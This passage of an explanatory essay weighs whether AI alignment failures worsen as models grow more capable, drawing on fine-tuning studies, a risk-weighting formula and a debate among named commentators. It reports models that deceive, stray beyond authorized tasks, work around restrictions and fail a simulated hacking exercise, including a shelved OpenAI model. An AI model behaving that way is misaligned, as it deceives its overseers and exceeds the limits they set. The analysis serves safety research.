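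Evidence that a failure grows with capability is harder to find. Betley and colleagues found that misbehavior spread most strongly in GPT-4o and one other model, and more weakly in several less capable ones. That could mean more capable models draw broader conclusions from the same bad examples, but other researchers later produced the effect in very small models too. Kutasov and colleagues tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models. They had seen no sign that their methods worked less well on more capable models, but had no systematic evidence either way.

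OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also ambiguous evidence. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that the company had canceled the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Mowshowitz would expect a newer model to behave worse. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after saying its requirements had become stricter. If the later model was at least as capable and met those requirements, greater capability alone did not cause the problem, though the actual cause is not given in the reports.

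Capability clearly does increase the damage a failure can cause. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic called it apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, but also more capable of working around restrictions. Expected harm can be written as

*N* × *p* × *h*

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the chance of a serious failure in each and *h* the average harm from a failure. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, *p* in the simulated hacking exercise fell by a factor of about 2.5. If companies gave the newer model three times as many tasks, the expected harm would still rise, even if each failure did no more damage than before.

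Pope can fairly say that alignment techniques have survived many advances in capability, and that when they failed, developers could often reduce the problem by changing the training, sometimes without knowing its exact cause. Mowshowitz can fairly respond that some failures were worse than the tests had predicted, and that nobody has yet tried these techniques on a system far more capable than people. Developers could test this disagreement directly by applying the same alignment training to increasingly capable models and measuring how their behavior changes in situations the training did not cover. They could run much of that experiment now. Byrnes's concern is how a model's motives change after months of making discoveries and building on them, and the experiment could address that only if its models could already learn that way.
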